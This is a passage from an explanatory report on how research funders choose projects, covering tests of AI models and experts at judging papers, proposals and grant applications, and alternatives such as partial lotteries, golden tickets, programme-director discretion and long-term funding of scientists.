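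Part of the gap reflects where judges drew the lines between tiers rather than how they ranked the pitches. Six of the eleven general-purpose models put no articles in the lowest tier. When asked only which of two pitches had appeared in the better journal, three of these models were right 74% to 79% of the time, compared with 84% for a trained model. The experts had a similar problem with tiers, agreeing moderately well on which pitches were better but hardly at all on the exact tiers. They might have come much closer to the trained model on the paired task, but Gong and colleagues didn't give it to them.

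The trained models were also more accurate when they were more confident, unlike the models in the natural science test. Across eight social science fields, they were correct about 95% of the time on the 10% of pitches they were most confident about. The management experts' confidence was not significantly related to their accuracy.

However, a journal's tier records what editors and reviewers decided, so a model that matched it perfectly would repeat their mistakes. For example, a model trained to imitate the medical journals that Siler, Lee and Bero studied would learn to reject papers like the 14 most-cited ones those journals turned down. Such a model could also make a shared bias more harmful, as adding reviewers with the same prejudice does.

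Gong and colleagues argue that journal decisions are a better training target than citations, because citations depend on a journal's prestige and take years to arrive. That makes sense for a model meant to reproduce editors' judgment, but citations have an advantage for a funder that wants to know what will be useful, because they come from people who had a chance to use the work. Both targets go out of date. The model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 put about 50% too many recent pitches in the top tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards at the leading journals.

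Other tests measure how well models forecast what researchers will work on next. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

A match of this kind shows that an idea was popular rather than good, and vague ideas match more easily. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, found that an older model, Qwen2.5, scored higher than GPT-4.1 on a similar test. Qwen2.5 also made broader forecasts, but the researchers couldn't tell how much this contributed to its lead.

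### Researchers' preferences

Some research results can't be measured soon enough to be useful, so the only available standard is the judgment of experienced people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project at the AI company Anthropic, tested how well models match researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points. Another researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

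The 77% comes from pairs of proposals that Baig and colleagues selected for agreement. Four researchers scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preferences agreed with those of the other pair of researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussion, agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, and 77% when the two proposals' scores also differed by at least two points out of five.

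Earlier studies found that discussion didn't increase agreement between separate grant panels. The rise from 53% to 68% doesn't necessarily contradict them, because it combines the effects of discussion and of dropping the less confident judgments.

The 77% is also an indirect estimate. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew the score of a random researcher from the other pair, so the two scores in a comparison might come from different people. The more usual measure uses only cases in which another researcher had scored both proposals. It gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

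The models couldn't discuss the proposals with anyone, which may account for some of their deficit. More importantly, nobody carried the proposals out. If a model disagreed with the researchers because it found a flaw they had missed, its answer would be scored as an error. The result is good evidence that Fable 5 judges proposals differently from these researchers, but it gives no indication of whether the model or the researchers would choose more successful projects.

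### Scores on real grant applications

Funders keep applications and reviews confidential, so few researchers have been able to test models on them. For *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), Thelwall, Pride and colleagues obtained 2,267 applications submitted to two UK research councils in 2023, and the reviewers' scores. They had to work inside a secure system with no internet connection, which limited them to small and medium-sized models. The best was Gemma 3 27B, a Google model well behind the strongest available. They averaged ten Gemma scores for each application.

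That average had a correlation of 0.19 with an individual reviewer's score, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. These figures imply that the model would correlate at about 0.38 with the average opinion of very many reviewers, and a single reviewer at about 0.49. The model was therefore somewhat worse than a single reviewer at predicting the average opinion, but it read only two sections of each application. If the reviewers' average was right, the model would pick the better of two applications 57% to 61% of the time.

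The gap was much wider at the next stage, when panel members scored the applications that had passed the first reviews. The model's correlation with a panel member's score was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two panel members. But unlike the model, the panel members had already seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which probably pushed their scores closer together.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) found a similar result for an older set of 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships, from 1994. When Gemma 3 27B read only titles and summaries, its scores correlated at 0.33 with the experts' scores, about half the level of agreement between reviewers. When it read the full text, the correlation was 0.24. The sample is too small to be sure the difference is real, but it may mean that the model was responding more to the topic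 than to the details of the plan.

Correlations this low don't justify replacing a panel with a model, but a funder could use a model to find weak applications. The Spanish foundation la Caixa already does this. Two people take a quick look at the applications its models score lowest, and the foundation rejects an application early only if both agree that it is weak. According to Sandström and Thelwall, this has slightly reduced the number of full reviews.

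Neither study compared the models' scores with what the projects later produced, so neither can show whether the models or the reviewers were right when they disagreed. An earlier analysis, which Thelwall and colleagues cite, found that older machine learning methods could predict some of the results of projects at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, but it had no expert scores for comparison.

Language models are hard to test properly on old grant applications. Any current model was trained on text about the medical discoveries made since 1994, so hindsight could affect its rating of a proposal from that year. A funder could use a model whose training data end before the awards, or record a current model's forecasts for new applications and wait several years for the results.

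### Choosing experiments one at a time

The clearest case of a model outperforming experts comes from a task in which participants could learn as they went. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI development, in areas such as choosing training data for a language model. Models and human experts designed the experiments, and a separate AI program wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, so that differences in programming skill would not decide the outcome. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single high-end chip.

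At least two experts tried each problem, 24 in all. Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5's typical attempt with the best human one, which is a demanding test for the model. The model was 2.3 times as efficient (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay.

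The main objection is that this is optimisation on a fixed problem. Someone else had chosen the question, and the model received a quick, reliable score of its progress after every experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this. To test how much it matters, they withheld the scoring rule from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, on four of the problems, and its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts in the comparison also still had the scoring rule.

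They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas and found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either. The problems may have rewarded good combinations of known methods.

The experts had one clear advantage over Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

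A grant panel has no intermediate results to learn from, so foresight matters more to it than efficiency. Jaffe and Sherburn tested foresight separately by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Measuring the limits of prediction requires repeating experiments, so they also ran 24 experiments nine times each to find out how much scores varied for reasons no forecaster could know.

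In these experiments, repeating the previous score as the forecast gave an average error of 0.61 on Jaffe and Sherburn's scale, of which at least 0.21, or about a third, was unavoidable. The models closed about half of the gap between those two figures. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't ask the experts to make the same predictions.

### Designing a study and choosing a question

Models may be much better at working out how to answer a question than at choosing one worth answering. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics, and showed them summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist, as examples of good work. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with shortened versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would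 answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

Models released before 2026 nearly always lost on design, and graders preferred GPT-4's designs only 9% of the time. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have won on design. They proposed natural experiments, in which an accident of law or history creates a fair comparison, whereas earlier models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't. But the graders still mostly preferred Snyder's questions.

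The models' lead on design may be smaller than it looks. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and methods have improved since then. His studies also had to work with real data, while the models' proposals were never carried out. Si and colleagues found that ratings of AI-written ideas fell much more than ratings of human ones once researchers carried them out.

The finding about questions is also hard to interpret because, as Hall and Myers report, the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, which left no clear standard for judging a model. NIH reviewers also agree poorly about a project's significance, so a model's help is hardest to test on that judgment, which the agency now tells reviewers to put first.

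## Lotteries, single-reviewer overrides and other ways to select

A funder that ranks proposals by average score relies on its panels' foresight for every award. A funder that doubts this foresight can choose a method that depends on it less. In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough, and the funder draws the winners from these at random. A golden ticket lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest of the panel. Some funders leave the choice to a single official or support scientists for years without judging each project. Critics of grant competitions have also suggested paying for results after the work is done.

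### The case for drawing lots

In *Research Funding*, the microbiologists Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall propose that NIH panels should sort applications only into those that deserve funding and those that don't. A computer would then draw the winners from the deserving group. If the agency could fund 10% of applications, this group might contain the top 20% to 30%. Losing applications would go into the next draw four months later, though each scientist could enter only one application at a time. Panels would no longer meet to debate rankings, and new investigators could have their own draw with better odds.

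Fang and Casadevall argue that panels can't rank good applications accurately, that trying to do so wastes time and money, and that a lottery would be unbiased. They are right about accuracy close to the funding line, where a difference of one or two percentile points means almost nothing. But their lottery pool extends well beyond that range. Winners drawn at random from the top 30% would have an average percentile of 15, compared with 5 if the agency funded the top 10% in order. By Li and Agha's overall estimate, that means about 15% fewer citations. Drawing from the top 20% would mean about 8% fewer.

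The next table shows how much a funder loses by using a draw if it supports 13% of applicants and its panels' scores correlate with outcomes at 0.2. The last column uses the heavy-tailed outcomes from the earlier worked example (s = 1.5).

| Who enters the draw | Gain over random choice, bell curve | Value compared with random choice, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the top 13% win) | 0.33σ | 1.6 times |
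| Top 25% | 0.25σ | 1.4 times |
| Top 50% | 0.16σ | 1.2 times |
| Top 60% | 0.13σ | 1.2 times |
| Everybody | 0 | 1.0 times |

These figures assume that scores are equally informative throughout the ranking. If a panel can recognise the worse half of proposals but can't rank the better half, a draw from the better half loses nothing. Among funded grants, however, Li and Agha found that scores were most informative near the top. A funder can allow for this by picking the best proposals and drawing lots for the rest. The Volkswagen Foundation, Germany's largest private research funder, has done this in one programme since 2017, according to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*. Its panel filters out the weaker proposals and picks the strongest for half of the money, and the remaining winners come from a draw.

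The claim about prejudice holds for the draw but not for the screening before it. In the earlier example of a shared bias against novelty, if a draw among the top half replaced the ranking, novel proposals would lose 23% of their awards instead of 40%. A wider pool reduces the harm from a shared bias but also makes less use of what the reviewers know.

Supporters also hope that chance will help unusual ideas. *Funding Science by Lottery* (2015) argues that the usefulness of a line of research changes over time, so some randomness can offset reviewers' preference for the familiar. Avin (2018), in *Mavericks and Lotteries*, notes that three early schemes, two in New Zealand and one at the Volkswagen Foundation, aimed to encourage novel ideas. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* offers some evidence that this works. In one programme, unconventional work became more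 strongly associated with winning after a draw replaced fine-grained ranking. The winners' citation results also varied more, which suggests that their projects were riskier but doesn't show that they were worth more on average.

Fang and Casadevall also compare a funding lottery to an index fund, which buys a broad range of shares and often does better than professional stock-pickers. The comparison is misleading because a share's price reflects what other investors know. Someone who buys shares at random therefore pays less for a company with poor prospects, but a funder who picks proposals at random pays as much for a hopeless one as for a promising one.

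### What competing for grants costs

Running the panels is cheap compared with the grants themselves. Fang and Casadevall put the annual budget of the NIH's Center for Scientific Review at $110 million, less than 0.4% of the NIH's budget at the time. Most of the burden falls on applicants, who spend their time writing proposals. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which lead investigators spent 116 hours on each proposal to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). If 28% of proposals succeed, as they did at the NSF in 2020, that is about 410 hours for every award. At the NIH's success rate of 13%, it would be almost 900 hours.

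In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) used the economic theory of contests to work out how much of this effort is wasted. In their model, each scientist has one idea and decides how much work to put into the proposal. Good ideas are easier to write up well, so the quality of a proposal is some guide to the quality of the idea. But as awards become scarcer, scientists must work harder on their proposals to stand out, which leaves less time for research.

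Suppose the best possible project is worth 100, poor ideas are much more common than good ones, and reviewers judge perfectly. With Gross and Bergstrom's baseline numbers, a funder that supports the top 15% of proposals gets projects worth 81 on average. But scientists give up research worth 63 per award to write proposals, so the net gain is only 18. If the funder picks the same number of winners at random from the top 45%, the average project is worth 66, but the lost research falls to 38 and the net gain rises to 28. Scientists put less effort into proposals because a proposal in the top 45% now has only a one-in-three chance of a grant.

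The waste is greater if a grant also brings its winner prestige or promotion. If these are worth another 25 to the scientist, applicants to the ranked competition will give up research worth 85 for each funded project worth 81, and science would be better off without the programme. The draw would still produce a small gain. Gross and Bergstrom chose all these numbers as illustrations and did not fit them to data. Imperfect reviewing makes the waste less extreme because scientists have less reason to polish a proposal that is already good.

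Two reforms support the view that the effort researchers put into an application depends more on the size of the grant and their chance of winning it than on the application's length. In 2014 Australia's main medical research funder halved the length of its applications, but researchers spent more time on them. Two NSF divisions asked for short preliminary proposals before full ones, but this didn't meaningfully reduce applicants' total workload, and the divisions later dropped the preliminary stage.

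The model's conclusion depends on how much of the work on a proposal is useful. Gross and Bergstrom assume that scientists recover a third of their effort by sharpening their ideas. Myers (2022), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, argues that society may benefit too, because applicants often develop and publish their ideas even if they don't win. If that benefit outweighs the scientist's effort, a competition is better than a lottery, and it becomes more productive as competition increases.

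Myers's evidence comes from a survey of 2,640 US professors, who expected to spend about seven hours a week seeking grants, or 15% of their working time. Among professors expecting similar amounts of funding, those with more teaching and administration expected to do less research, but there was no clear drop among those who planned to spend more time on grants. This is only weak evidence that grant writing is useful, because 3.3% of the professors invited completed the survey, they were forecasting their own time, and those with exciting ideas may plan to do more grant writing and more research.

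*Reforming research funding* (Bornmann and Schweiger, 2025) proposes that funders support studies that a journal has reviewed at the planning stage and promised to publish whatever the result, perhaps choosing among them by lottery. Applicants who got no money would still have a published plan, so less of their effort would be wasted. The idea suits single studies better than large programmes or work whose main product is software.

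Funders with too many applications sometimes limit who can apply instead. Panels at the European Research Council that were meant to handle 50 to 150 applications received more than 250 in 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), a Chinese account of a feature in *Nature*. The council planned to make some unsuccessful applicants wait an extra year before reapplying. More than 1,000 researchers signed a letter of protest, and the council withdrew the new limits for four of its grant schemes 13 days later.

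### Four lotteries in practice

More than a dozen funders have used or tested a partial lottery, according to *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026), another summary of the *Nature* feature. The funders differ mainly in how much they leave to chance.

The Swiss National Science Foundation leaves the least to chance. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) treat each score as the sum of the proposal's quality, the reviewer's usual harshness or generosity, and random error. They use this model to calculate the probability that each proposal is better than each of its rivals. A proposal's expected rank is one plus the sum of the probabilities that its rivals are better. For example, if four rivals have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being better, the expected rank is 2.9.

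The model also gives a range of plausible ranks for each proposal. The foundation draws a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. It funds proposals clearly above the line, rejects those clearly below it, and enters those whose ranges cross it into a lottery.

Heyard and colleagues applied the method to the panel scores from a 2020 call for postdoctoral fellowships. In three of the five panels, it found a clear enough gap at the funding line to make a draw unnecessary. In each of the other two, a draw would pick two winners from four proposals, so draws would decide only 4 of the 32 awards.

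The draw is this small partly because the foundation chose ranges that cover only the middle 50% of a proposal's plausible ranks, so the true rank has an even chance of lying outside the range. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% level a political choice, made to keep the groups small while lotteries are controversial. Requiring stronger evidence to separate proposals would send more of them into the draw.

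The ranking method can help even without a lottery. In simulations with ten reviewers and 50 proposals, it reduced the average squared error in the ranks from 4.3 to 3.7, mainly by correcting for harsh and generous reviewers.

Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer grants, worth NZ$150,000 each, by lottery among all the proposals that qualify. The grants are for unconventional ideas, which reviewers may find hardest to rank.

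The British Academy has used a similar design since 2022 for small grants in the humanities and social sciences. About 60% of applications pass the quality check and enter the draw. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the number of applicants rose by about 70%. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%.

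These researchers' share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications both before and after the change. So the lottery seems to have affected who applied more than how applicants fared. The Academy had hoped for this, because some people at less famous universities had assumed they had no chance. But there was no comparison group, so something else may have changed who applied. The growth in applications could also cancel out the time saved for applicants. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the research turned out.

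A German foundation that funds new teaching methods holds a lottery before peer review in its Freiraum programme. Applicants first write a statement of up to 1,500 characters. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) report in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* that 5,792 eligible applicants entered the lottery in 2024. The foundation invited 500 of them to write full proposals, received 461 and funded 152.

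Luebber and colleagues surveyed applicants and reviewers and estimated that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, or 8% of the €50 million available. They estimated that reviewing full proposals from everyone who would still have applied would have cost €13.1 million, so the 68% saving is relative to a hypothetical competition. The most important figures came from the survey about full proposals, which only 82 applicants answered.

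Applicants and their collaborators spent almost 11 hours on each short statement, or about 65,000 hours in total. By the same estimates, they spent about 33,000 hours on the full proposals.

An early draw saves time but passes over many good ideas. Suppose projects are as unequal in value as in the worked example and reviewers' scores correlate with value at 0.2. Funding the top-scoring 4% of all applicants, roughly the success rate of a conventional competition here, would give projects worth 1.8 times the average. Funding the top-scoring 30% of a randomly drawn group would give projects worth 1.4 times the average. If applicants' time is counted as a cost along with the grants, the conventional competition would produce about 15% more value per euro. If the correlation were only 0.1, the two methods would be about equal.

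Women's share of applications rose from 41% to 45% under the lottery, and their share of awards rose from 38% to 47%. The comparison is with a single earlier year, when the foundation accepted the first 600 proposals to arrive, so it can't show how an early lottery compares with ordinary review. The increase in women's share of awards was only just statistically significant. Luebber and colleagues weren't allowed to read the proposals, so they couldn't assess their quality.

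### Lost information and public trust

The philosopher Baptiste Bedessem objects to lotteries because a proposal's value depends on how it fits with other research. It may need a method that has only just become available, or answer a question that other scientists are ready to build on. Reviewers who know the field can take this into account. The objection is strong against a draw among all qualified proposals, which would make no use of that knowledge. It is weaker against the Swiss design, where reviewers have already used what they know and still can't separate the proposals.

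Roumbanis (2023), in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, argues for dropping peer review altogether. This would save the most time, but it would also remove the screening of weak proposals, which is the part of peer review best supported by evidence.

Most scientists seem to want reviewers to keep some role. In one survey cited by Wang, scientists rejected purely random funding but accepted a draw after peer review. In another he cites, applicants for New Zealand's grants favoured randomisation by about two to one. The German applicants were almost evenly split. Most liked the lighter workload, but only a quarter thought the lottery would lead to better projects, and about a third thought it was fairer.

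The public may be harder to persuade. 虎嗅网 reports that when Adrian Barnett, one of the statisticians evaluating the British trial, suggested a lottery to Australian funders, a staff member feared the funders would look as if they didn't know what they were doing. In *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”*, Casadevall and Fang (2016) agree that the main obstacle is political, because agencies don't like to admit that peer review can't rank applications reliably.

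### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer override the panel and choose a proposal for funding. Unlike a lottery, it is based on the assumption that one reviewer's enthusiasm contains information that the average score hides. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one programme a golden ticket since 2017, and the NSF has proposed trials in its budget request for fiscal 2027. In data from one Swiss call, Wang found that 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one vote above the funding boundary, so many proposals could have been candidates for a golden ticket.

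Suppose four reviewers give one proposal scores of 8, 4, 4 and 4, and another proposal four 5s. Both average 5, but only the first has a strong supporter who might use a single-reviewer override to fund it. The first proposal is the better bet if that reviewer has noticed something the others missed, but if the 8 is just a generous score, the override would be based on an error that averaging would have reduced.

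Wang tested which explanation fits better on the 10,625 rejected ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 mentioned earlier. One rule selected papers with a lone supporter, measured by the gap between the highest and second-highest scores after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. Another selected the rejected papers with the highest average scores. Each rule selected a number of papers equal to 10% of those accepted that year, and Wang compared their citations two years later with those of a random draw from the same rejected papers.

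| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Average citation percentile compared with a random draw | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 points higher | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 points higher | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.9 points higher | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Lone supporter | 1.1 points lower | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Choosing papers by average score beat choosing those with a lone supporter by 7.75 percentile points (4.35 to 11.09). The lone-supporter rule did about as well as a lottery, with a difference inside the five-point margin that Wang treated as practically equal. Choosing by the highest single score seems to do well only because papers with one very high score tend to have high averages. Its advantage disappeared after adjustment for the average.

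Wang also compared 698 pairs of rejected papers that had the same average score and number of reviewers. In each pair, one paper had at least one score good enough for acceptance and the other had none. Their citations differed by 0.17 percentile points, with a range of −2.60 to 2.76. This is good evidence that a high score from one reviewer adds little to the average score as a predictor of citations.

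But these were papers rather than proposals, and no reviewer used a golden ticket. A reviewer with a single ticket would have to decide which proposal deserved it, and might use knowledge or a strength of conviction that a score doesn't record. Golden tickets are also meant to find rare breakthroughs, which a comparison of average citation percentiles could easily miss.

Villum Fonden could test how well a ticket that lets one reviewer override the others works in practice by comparing the projects funded this way with those next in line by average score. The published study of its programme relies on interviews and surveys about how grant winners saw risk, so it can't show whether the reviewers chose well.

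Villum has since added a lottery to the same programme. Growing interest had pushed down success rates, so in the last two rounds Villum has drawn lots to decide who may submit a full application, according to the Research on Research Institute's *‘Lottery First’ methods*.

### Leaving the choice to a programme director

At the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US agency for ambitious energy technology, outside experts review proposals but programme directors decide which to fund. This assumes that a well-informed official can learn more from the reviews than from their average score.

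A 2024 study by Goldstein and Kearney, as summarised by Wang, found that ARPA-E's directors tended to favour proposals that divided reviewers or that reviewers called creative. The resulting projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term. This is mildly encouraging, because an agency that wants unusual projects would accept somewhat worse short-term performance to get them.

But the study can't show that the directors' choices were better than those another rule would have produced, because it didn't compare them with the results of following the average score or drawing lots for the same number of awards. Short-term performance may also be a poor predictor of whether a technology eventually succeeds.

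A director can look for promising people instead of waiting for applications, which Gross and Bergstrom suggest as a way to reduce wasted effort. But one person's blind spots can then affect a whole programme. The NIH's new policy also gives officials more discretion, though they must choose among far more applications, on many more subjects, than ARPA-E's officials do, so ARPA-E's experience may not apply to the NIH.

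### Funding people for longer

A funder can also pick scientists and let them choose their own projects, because a scientist's average success is easier to predict than that of a single paper. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder in the United States, appoints biomedical researchers for several years at a time and judges them mainly on recent achievements. The NIH uses a similar system for scientists in its own laboratories, which receive about a tenth as much money as it gives to outside researchers.

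In a 2011 study, the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared Hughes investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who depended on NIH grants. The Hughes group produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can increase exceptional work, and attributes the result to the scheme's long-term tolerance of failure.

The main difficulty is that the institute chose these scientists because it expected them to do exceptionally well. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for past publications and other records, but the institute may have known about promising unpublished work or other qualities that aren't in any database. In that case, some of the difference reflects good selection rather than the freedom the scientists received. The money and prestige of the appointment may also have helped. A funder could separate these effects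 by choosing finalists and then drawing lots to decide who gets long, flexible awards and who gets ordinary grants.

Judging applicants rather than their proposals also makes it harder for newcomers to compete and can increase bias. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a comparison at Canada's main medical research funder. When reviewers focused on the applicant, 13.9% of men and 9.2% of women won grants. When they focused on the proposed research, men's and women's success rates did not differ significantly.

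### Paying for finished work

A funder needs the least foresight if it rewards good research after scientists have completed it. Gross and Bergstrom suggest this approach because scientists would compete by doing research instead of writing proposals, so the competition would waste less effort even when awards were scarce.

However, somebody still has to pay for the work beforehand. A scientist with a large laboratory can use existing funds, but a newcomer would need a university or another backer to judge the idea in advance, and that backer might be no better at it than a grant panel. Gross and Bergstrom also warn that successful groups would keep getting richer, and that scientists would start to pursue whatever measure of success the funder used.

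Rewards for results could also discourage risky work. In the earlier example, a project had a 5% chance of being worth 100. A scientist who tried ten such projects would have about a 60% chance of never succeeding, and so of never being paid, even though each project was worth more on average than the safe alternative. Unlike most individual researchers, a large institution could spread that risk over hundreds of scientists.

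The funder would also have to decide how long to wait before rewarding research. Novel papers tend to gain recognition slowly, so early rewards would favour familiar work, but waiting longer would delay the money scientists receive.
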